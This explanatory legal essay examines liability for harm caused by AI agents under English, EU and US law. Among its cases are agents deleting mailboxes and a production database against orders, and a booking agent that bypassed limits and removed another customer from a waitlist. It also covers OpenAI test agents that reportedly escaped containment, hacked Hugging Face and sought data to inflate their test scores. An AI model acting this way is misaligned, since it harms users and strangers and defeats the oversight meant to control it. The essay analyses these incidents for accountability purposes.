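| Giving it access | Withholds powers the task doesn't require | Connects it with full permissions |
| Supervising it | Approves actions that are hard to reverse and looks at the results | Leaves it running with approvals switched off |
| Responding to a failure | Changes the permissions before using it again | Accepts the apology and carries on |

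Trying an agent on a copy has limits, since Yue's worked well on a toy inbox for weeks before she connected the real one.

Official advice can be much stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, recommends that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person review and approve what the agents do, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. Work in Maya's mailbox would not count as low-risk and non-sensitive, and neither would many of the jobs people buy agents to do. This is security advice, not a legal standard, but a court may take such guidance into account. Professionals face higher expectations. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that a professional who uses AI without checking that it suits the task, or without overseeing its output, is likely to be negligent under English law. A professional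 may also be negligent for *not* using AI in some circumstances.

Even a careless user may not have to pay. Because Tomas's loss is purely financial, he would still have to persuade a court that Maya owed him a duty to protect him from it.

### The Legal Statement of July 2026

The Legal Statement by Lavy and colleagues isn't binding, but judges will probably find it persuasive, as Mishcon de Reya expects. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce that published it, and courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

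Its main conclusion is that existing law, chiefly contract and negligence, can mostly handle harm from AI without a new liability regime. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. This is a prediction, since by the paper's own account no court appears to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet.

The statement also rejects, for most cases, the argument that an agent breaks the chain of causation when it ignores a user's order. A user might base that argument on the example of a knife manufacturer, who isn't usually liable for a stabbing because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain between the sale and the injury. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question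 were unforeseeable".

The words "of the kind" mean Maya didn't have to foresee that the agent would delete Tomas's message, only that it might delete things it shouldn't. The statement also takes account of the supervision someone *should* have exercised, so a user can't use having been asleep at the time as a defence.

But this passage is about causation, and it doesn't make users pay whenever an agent misbehaves. The claimant still has to show that someone was careless. According to the statement, the risk of harm "lies where it falls" unless there is fault, a contract or a special rule, so in the example Tomas bears it.

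Lawyers also draw different lessons from the statement about highly autonomous systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. According to A&O Shearman, the statement acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. Both may be right, because greater autonomy gives the developer more influence over the outcome but also makes it harder to foresee and explain. Users can't tell from this how much of the loss a court would leave them to bear.

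### Duties that no one can hand over

A user can be liable however careful it was if its duty is non-delegable, meaning that it cannot pass the duty to somebody else. Examples are a hospital's duty to protect its patients and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. In the statement's example, an NHS trust uses another company's diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

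This comes close to treating the tool like an employee. If a hospital's AI agent ignored an instruction and cancelled a patient's urgent scan, the hospital couldn't defend itself by showing that it had given the instruction. This approach is unlikely to help Tomas, a prospective tenant, because courts have recognised such duties mainly towards people in someone's care or employment.

### Proving what the user's carelessness caused

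A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This isn't necessarily harder to show when several parties were careless. In the PocketOS case, either a token with narrower powers or a confirmation step at Railway would have prevented the deletion, so each omission meets the test on its own.

The test fails when several careless acts combine to cause one harm but none was necessary or sufficient for it. According to the statement, there is no reason in principle why courts couldn't then ask whether each party *materially contributed* to the damage, as they already do in industrial disease cases. *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), an asbestos case, applied an even more generous rule, under which it was enough that a careless employer had materially increased the risk. Courts haven't applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it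 would be little help with a lost flat.

A court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep information it should have kept helps explain why nobody can reconstruct what happened. If Maya deleted the session log, she could damage her own defence. Experiments that rerun the system with different inputs or guardrails may also serve as proof.

### Is the statement too optimistic?

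Lavy told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user", meaning that someone has decided to deploy the AI. A victim therefore has someone to sue, but that user may not have been careless. Respondents to the consultation asked about cases where deploying the AI was reasonable but harm followed anyway. Under the statement, victims in those cases have no remedy in negligence, and Lavy stressed that his team had avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be.

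Lavy considers the gap in proving causation more theoretical than real, and points to how courts have handled claims over mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Those claims involved a fatal disease and a long history of litigation, so judges may be less willing to relax the rules for a wiped mailbox, and few people will pay for an appeal to test this. Before the final version appeared, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that it needed to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) welcomed the draft in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), but asked for several areas to be explored further.

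The statement also covers less than its headline suggests. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it, notes that it leaves out data protection, the formation of contracts by AI, and the economic torts (wrongs such as unlawful interference with someone's business). A company that gives an agent access to its email would want to know about all three.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt booked flights to Toronto in November 2022 after their grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, passengers could not apply after travelling. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

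According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but never explained why. The tribunal paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which is the argument the case is now famous for. It called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as simply part of the website.

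However, Air Canada lost because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not because it was automatically liable for its software. The tribunal didn't specify what reasonable care would have involved. It had no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether a language model wrote the answer.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling in that case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline sent an employee who failed to produce the contract terms the airline relied on.

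The claim also depended on a false statement that Moffatt had reasonably believed. Maya's agent told Tomas nothing. *Moffatt* would be a useful comparison if the agent had told him that the flat was his and he had then turned down another one. The only part of the decision that applies to actions is its refusal to treat software as a party separate from the business that uses it, and that only identifies the defendant.

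### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

The German case also concerned false statements. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams and other shady practices. The Munich regional court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

Google has long had some protection from liability in Germany when its search engine only shows what others have written. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises why the court refused that protection for AI Overviews: the summaries used their own wording, some claims appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)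 reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves. Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management, so the decision may be overturned.

We can learn little from the ruling about users like Maya. Google built the system, ran it and published the results on its own site, so the case involved no separate user. The court also ordered Google to stop, not to pay damages. German courts can grant such an injunction without finding fault, but they normally have to find fault before awarding damages.

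The court cited the concern about leaving victims without a remedy as a reason to deny Google a special protection from liability for other people's content. That concern could apply equally to an agent that deletes or cancels things, but Maya has no such protection, and Tomas still needs a legal basis for his claim.

### The fitness-class booking

The Australian case does involve an action, but no court has ruled on it. In August 2026 ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent reportedly got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent as replying that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. The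 booking system had let it remove another customer. When Andrew asked it to put that customer back, it said it couldn't.

Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the stranger lost a place in the class, but the Australian Signals Directorate and Information Age mention only the waiting list. Most of the story comes from Andrew's account and his agent's messages. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, which made many readers suspicious. The Directorate treated the incident as a useful warning, but it was responding to the ABC's report and announced no findings of its own.

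If the account is true, Andrew's agent, unlike Yue's, didn't disobey an order. He asked for a higher place on a list, and the agent got it in a way he hadn't approved. His request was also riskier than it sounds, since he could move up only if someone ahead of him left or dropped back. If he already knew that the agent had bypassed the booking limits, he had a warning that it might exploit the system again. His choice of model could matter too. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse such actions.

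The customer who lost the place would struggle to show a loss worth suing over. The company behind the booking software might claim the cost of investigating and fixing the flaw, but Andrew could reply that it would have had to fix the flaw anyway. He could also ask for a reduction in damages because the company had let any customer cancel another's booking. English law would allow that reduction for a claimant's own carelessness, and according to the Legal Statement, there is no reason to make an exception for AI.

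## What can a user recover from the companies that supplied the agent?

An AI agent can also harm its own user, as happened to Yue, Lemkin and Crane. Anyone who signs up for an agent accepts the supplier's terms, which usually leave most of the loss with the user.

### What suppliers' contracts offer

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as of September 2026, users of the Cursor coding agent bear all the risks of relying on its "Suggestions", a term that covers code, outputs and "other functions". Users who let Cursor run commands without asking first also accept the risk of data loss and are "solely responsible" for having safeguards in place. Anysphere added the general wording on risk in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025), so it was probably in force when Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026.

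Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes the customer liable for every use of the hosting service that results from the access it provides. This presumably includes commands an AI agent sends with the customer's token. The agreement also requires the customer to keep its own backups. Crane's account doesn't mention which Railway plan PocketOS had, so PocketOS may have accepted different terms.

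| | Cursor | Railway, enterprise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None; "as is" | Almost none; "as is" |
| Lost data | The user's risk if commands run without review | Excluded |
| Most the supplier will pay | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees |
| Exceptions to that cap | Only those the law requires | Fraud, wilful misconduct, gross negligence and a few others |
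| Governing law | Texas | California |

Suppose a company pays Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month. The caps are then $1,200 and $6,000, so a company that lost $80,000 could recover at most $7,200, or 9%, even if it won against both. It would probably get less, because both contracts also exclude lost profits.

Anthropic makes users responsible for "all activity" under their accounts, which could include things an agent did against the user's orders. The same term would be unremarkable for an online shop, where the account holder normally does everything.

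Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. It lets anyone use the code for free, but offers no warranty and excludes the authors' liability for any claim. An OpenClaw user may still have a contract with the company that supplies the model.

### When the law overrides the contract

Consumers can escape such terms more easily than businesses can. In the United Kingdom, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and a supplier can't avoid this by choosing Texas law if the contract has a close connection with the UK. EU law also frees consumers from unfair terms. Under section 46 of the UK Act, if digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. This seems to cover an agent that deletes family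 photos from a laptop. Whether it covers the loss of a mailbox on a mail provider's servers is less certain, because the damaged content has to belong to the consumer.

A British business can ask a court to strike down an unreasonable exclusion of liability under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but it may lose this protection if foreign law governs its contract. American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, although many refuse when the supplier was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately.

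Anysphere chose Texas law, which could help small companies. The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets a business with assets under $25 million sue over false statements about a product or service, and makes that right hard to waive in standard terms. A court might therefore refuse to apply Anysphere's cap to such a claim.

### Pure economic loss and lost data

A user may have no contract with the company at fault, for instance if a vendor buys access to a model from a developer and resells it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that negligence law often determines who bears the loss in that situation. But courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss.

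In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that solidified in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it couldn't melt until the power came back. The same careless act caused both losses, but only the first resulted from physical damage.

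American courts draw a similar line. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that these businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise produce an almost unlimited number of claims. The same worry applies to a hosting company whose customers have customers of their own.

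A user who has lost data would therefore like a court to treat the deletion as property damage, but English courts have been unwilling to treat information as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's database could not withhold it until the publisher paid, because the law only recognises possession of tangible things. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 leaves courts free to recognise new kinds of property but doesn't settle whether a company's booking records qualify.

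A lawyer could argue instead that a deletion physically alters the disk. But a user who stores data in the cloud doesn't own the disk, and people generally can't sue in negligence for damage to somebody else's property. So the argument is stronger for Yue's Mac mini than for PocketOS's database.

American courts disagree about whether losing data counts as damage to physical property, mostly in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming from computers' memory as physical damage. Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul*, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property.

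### The user's own carelessness

Even a user with a good claim may recover less if they were careless. Most American states reduce the damages by the claimant's share of the blame, but some, including Texas, award nothing to a claimant who was more than half to blame.

| The company's share of the blame | Damages in California | Damages in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 60% | $40,000 | Nothing |

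The contractual caps would apply on top of this. English courts also reduce damages in proportion, at least in negligence and some contract claims.

Suppliers will mostly point to broad access and missing backups. PocketOS had stored a powerful token in a file its agent could read, and its most recent separate backup was three months old. Crane himself quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway now advises customers to protect production data in three ways, including an export stored with another provider or on their own laptop.

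PocketOS could reasonably answer some of this. Abdelwahab accepts that getting a token with such broad access was "the path of least resistance". A customer who follows the easiest path through a supplier's product is less to blame than one who ignores an on-screen warning. The missing backup is harder to excuse, since disks fail and employees delete things even without AI.

### The EU's new product liability rules

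The caps described above would not limit a consumer's claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for the harm a defective product causes, and no contract can limit or exclude that liability. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

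Vendors constantly update agents that are already on sale, so it will matter when an updated agent counts as a new product. In general, it does if the update changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Giving an email assistant control of the whole computer might qualify, but lengthening its list of stop phrases would not.

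#### Which companies are liable

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. The vendor would be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer would presumably be the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the victim could claim the full amount from either company. But a vendor isn't responsible for a component just because its product can connect to it. A user who adds a different model or a third-party add-on may have to claim against whoever made it.

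Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, for instance in exchange for money or personal data. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be liable for its defects, while volunteers who contributed code would not.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that deletes everything in an inbox it was told not to touch is probably defective in this sense, but one that only tidies the inbox badly is not.

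The directive's introductory notes, which guide courts in interpreting it, address several arguments a vendor might try. Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe, so listing every possible failure in the terms wouldn't help the vendor much. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they stop concentrating, which could cover a user who approves two hundred harmless commands and then approves a harmful one. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which leaves little room for the responsibility-gap argument.

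A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so OpenClaw's additional stop phrases would not be enough to win a case like Yue's.

#### What the victim has to prove

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the case is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

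If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, claimants only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A user with screenshots like Yue's would have a good chance of getting the session logs this way. Without such a rule, a claimant in a small case might have to hire an expert just to find out what to ask for.

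A company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A court may reduce the damages if the victim was at fault, but not on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage. A vendor would therefore have to pay the consumer in full even if a careless hosting company had made the deletion irreversible.

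#### Whose losses count

The directive protects only individuals, so companies can't claim. It covers death and personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of recovering it. It doesn't cover pure economic loss or privacy breaches on their own.

The directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life as property, but it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses that data privately. It therefore doesn't cover Maya's work mailbox. Tomas can't use the directive either, because the deleted message was in Maya's mailbox and his own loss was purely financial.

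#### National laws

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A consumer generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Anyone with a claim in early 2027 should first check whether their country has passed its law.

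### Product liability in Britain and the United States

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 may cover AI built into a physical product, such as the smart fridge in Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). It probably doesn't cover a separate program, which is what most agents are. An AI system doesn't count as electricity, which the Act covers, just because its outputs travel as electrical signals. So a British user will mostly have to rely on the contract and then on negligence.

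American law varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI agents resemble traditional products closely enough that existing law can handle them with some adjustments. It proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This could matter a great deal, because American courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing defects but often require something close to carelessness for design defects.

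Even so, the change would do little for most people who lose data. American product liability law also excludes most purely economic losses, so the claimant would again have to persuade a court to treat deleted data as damaged property.

### Who could claim after the PocketOS deletion?

No court is known to have ruled on the PocketOS incident, so the following table analyzes possible claims. Railway recovered the data, so the remaining losses would be things like staff time, bookings that went wrong and customers who left.

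| Claimant | Against | Possible ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Anthropic | Negligence, or a defect in the model | Probably no contract; the loss is economic |
| PocketOS | Cursor | Misleading statements about its safeguards | "As is" terms and the cap |
| PocketOS | Railway | Breach of contract, or gross negligence | Exclusion of data loss; the duty to keep backups |
| Rental firms | PocketOS | Failure to provide the booking service | PocketOS's own terms, and its limited means |
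| Rental firms | Anthropic | Negligence | Pure economic loss; proving a fault in the model |
| Rental firms | Cursor | Negligence | Pure economic loss; Cursor didn't know them |
| Rental firms | Railway | Negligence | Pure economic loss |

The claim against Cursor depends on Cursor's marketing. Crane quotes documentation that described "Destructive Guardrails" which "can stop" commands that would destroy production environments. Anysphere could reply that "can stop" is not a guarantee, and that its terms are the "entire and exclusive understanding" between the parties. Such a clause excludes extra promises more reliably than it excuses false statements, so PocketOS might get past it, but PocketOS would have to show that the description was misleading and that it relied on that description. Crane says PocketOS also wrote its own safety rules, which Anysphere could cite as a sign that the company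 didn't fully rely on Cursor's.

If the enterprise agreement applied, PocketOS would need to prove gross negligence to recover more than the cap from Railway. In California, that means an extreme departure from what a careful company would do. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first responded to the deletion with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared eleven days before PocketOS's, an employee explained that deletions sent by a program were immediate and permanent, and that the documentation for programmers warned of this.

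The thread contains evidence for both sides. Railway evidently knew how the command worked and had at least one customer who had lost data, but PocketOS could have read the same warning. Abdelwahab also points out that customers' automated scripts had long relied on commands taking effect at once. Gross negligence seems unlikely on these facts. Ordinary negligence is easier to argue but would leave the cap in place.

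The rental firms' best claim is against PocketOS, because they had paid it for a booking system that stopped working. PocketOS could therefore owe its customers a lot while recovering very little from its own suppliers. It might have to pay even if the rental firms sued Railway instead. Under the enterprise agreement, a customer must cover Railway's losses from outside claims that result from the customer's negligence, and the twelve-month cap does not limit this obligation. If the claim arose from a token that PocketOS had carelessly left in a file, Railway could try to recover its losses from PocketOS.

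Even if all the companies had been European and the deletion had happened a year later, the EU directive would not have changed any of this, because the victims were businesses and the data was for professional use.

### A consumer who loses a private mailbox

Suppose Inês, who lives in Lisbon, buys a personal agent that first goes on sale in January 2027. She tells it to suggest emails to delete, and it permanently deletes her whole private mailbox. She pays a specialist €400 to recover most of it, but several years of family letters are gone.

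If Portugal has put the directive into national law by then, Inês has a much better claim than PocketOS. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the vendor can't hold her to a $100 cap. She can claim the €400, but whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the letters depends on Portuguese law. If the mail provider had restored everything for free, she would have had no material loss to claim.

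Her claim becomes uncertain if she sometimes used the mailbox for work. A court might reject it entirely, or it might look at each message and compensate her only for the private ones. The directive does not specify which. The vendor could also argue that she was at fault for giving the agent full access, although this is less convincing if the setup process prompted her to grant it.

Inês may also have trouble collecting the money. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets her claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. A vendor that sells downloads directly from Texas may have neither, and she would then have to enforce a Portuguese judgment in the United States to recover €400.

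## When must the developer pay strangers its agents have harmed?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Unlike Inês and PocketOS, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents that harmed it. OpenAI had trained the model and set the agents to work, so it was the developer, the vendor and the user. The attack is a good case for working out what a developer owes to strangers because nobody can argue about which of the three was at fault.

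### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well an experimental model could hack when the agents escaped a closed research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state says about 700 agents took roughly 17,600 separate actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports the allegation that the agents were trying to get data that would raise their test scores.

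The agents allegedly gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and obtained confidential information, including passwords or keys for its live systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases that California cites, at the software repository RubyGems, a German site called DseWiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, so the people affected may include many who have never used an OpenAI product.

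### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. Public nuisance is a much older claim against conduct that endangers or obstructs a large part of the public, such as fouling a river.

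Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly left out the safeguards it builds into its released models and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. Headwaters Wire identifies one as the requirement for continuous monitoring in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

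According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number doesn't show how many outsiders were harmed, since agents can escape control without leaving the company's network. In one incident, they allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI takes misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. The state's claims are still allegations, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

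### What the victims would get if California won

California wants an injunction ordering OpenAI to change how it operates, and abatement, which would require it to remove the continuing danger. It also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it gained unlawfully, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title doesn't include them.

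The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But California courts can also count a company's misleading statements to the public as violations. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million on that basis for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

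Neither the penalties nor the abatement money would depend on what the attack cost Hugging Face. Penalties go to the government, and abatement money pays for removing a hazard. In 2019, for example, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle California's lead paint case. The money was for making homes safer, not for compensating children the paint had already poisoned.

A victim could still benefit indirectly. The state can force OpenAI to hand over documents that a small claimant could not afford to fight for, although Bonta complains that his subpoenas have so far produced mostly published material and redacted messages. If the state won at trial, a court might also stop OpenAI from disputing the same facts in a later claim for compensation.

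### The private suits

A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued the same two OpenAI entities on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

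That computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue for compensation, but LASST doesn't own any of the computers, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law. This law lets a private party ask for an injunction if it has lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, as long as the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI might reply that a group devoted to safe technology loses nothing when it works on an AI incident.

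LASST has sued OpenAI, asking the court to prohibit it from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. LASST does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Hugging Face could ask for money but has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for this. A company whose business depends on AI developers may well prefer a private settlement to a public fight. The computer crime law gives it three years to sue.

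On 12 November, four other non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also asks only for an injunction, which would freeze development of the most advanced models. No defendant had responded by the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed in either private suit. Even if the plaintiffs won both, the organisations that the agents broke into would receive no compensation.

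### Would a negligence claim succeed?

Suppose Hugging Face did sue OpenAI for negligence in California. It would have to establish duty, foreseeability, breach and causation.

#### Duty to strangers

California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. OpenAI was running the tests itself, so Hugging Face wouldn't need to argue that OpenAI should have controlled somebody else.

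The bigger obstacle is the type of loss. Hugging Face probably spent money on engineers, security consultants and new credentials, and may have lost business. These all look like pure economic losses, which California's Supreme Court refused to compensate after the Los Angeles gas leak.

Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff had not committed trespass, because the emails neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. Agents with administrator access to servers could do much more to damage or impair them. But this kind of trespass requires an intentional act, so the case would help Hugging Face only by analogy, and would help even less if Hugging Face rents the servers from another company.

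#### Foreseeability

A company that tests whether a model can hack knows the model might do it. Bonta adds that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The general kind of harm, a break-in at someone else's company, was foreseeable, so it probably wouldn't be enough for OpenAI to reply that it expected individual agents to misbehave but didn't expect hundreds of them to cooperate.

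The long list of other incidents may be weaker evidence than it looks, because an incident counts as a warning only if OpenAI knew or should have known about it at the time. The agents attacked RubyGems in May, but this came to light only after July. The same test applies to the 80 losses of control.

LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of having known that its agents were running amok. If LASST can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to call the attack a surprise.

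#### Breach

Removing safeguards for a test isn't necessarily careless, because a developer can't measure how dangerous a model is if another program blocks every dangerous action. But the developer then has to rely on containment and monitoring, so a reasonable company would strengthen both.

Pusateri's remark about "every major AI lab" suggests an argument that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. Johnson (2026) gives this some support in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, which reports that the evaluation organisation METR told Congress that many leading developers mostly rely on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on prompts to restrain them.

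American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable anyway. The remark could also hurt OpenAI, because if every developer has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it. Its own monitoring policy would be evidence against it too, though a company isn't negligent merely because it missed a target it set for itself.

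Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, the two sides would argue about whether a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that live monitoring of every test costs $4 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a break-in from 20% to 5%. If a break-in costs outsiders $50 million, monitoring prevents an expected $7.5 million of harm a year, and a developer that leaves it out is careless. If a break-in costs them $10 million, monitoring prevents an expected $1.5 million, and the formula doesn't require it. OpenAI has the best information about the real numbers.

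#### Causation

The attack would not have happened without the tests, but Hugging Face would have to show that a precaution the developer failed to take would have prevented it. It seems able to show this for monitoring, because the attack lasted two and a half days and an engineer alerted on the first day could probably have stopped much of it.

OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was also at fault, since LASST says the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials. In California, this would only reduce the damages.

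Proof would be easier than in most agent cases. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on the attack on 26 August, so Hugging Face would start with far more information than Tomas has about Maya's mailbox.

### Is a model under test a product?

Under strict product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But American law generally applies this rule to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI was using the experimental model internally. The EU's product liability directive covers products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, which probably excludes a model used only in a closed test. It also allows only individuals to claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it.

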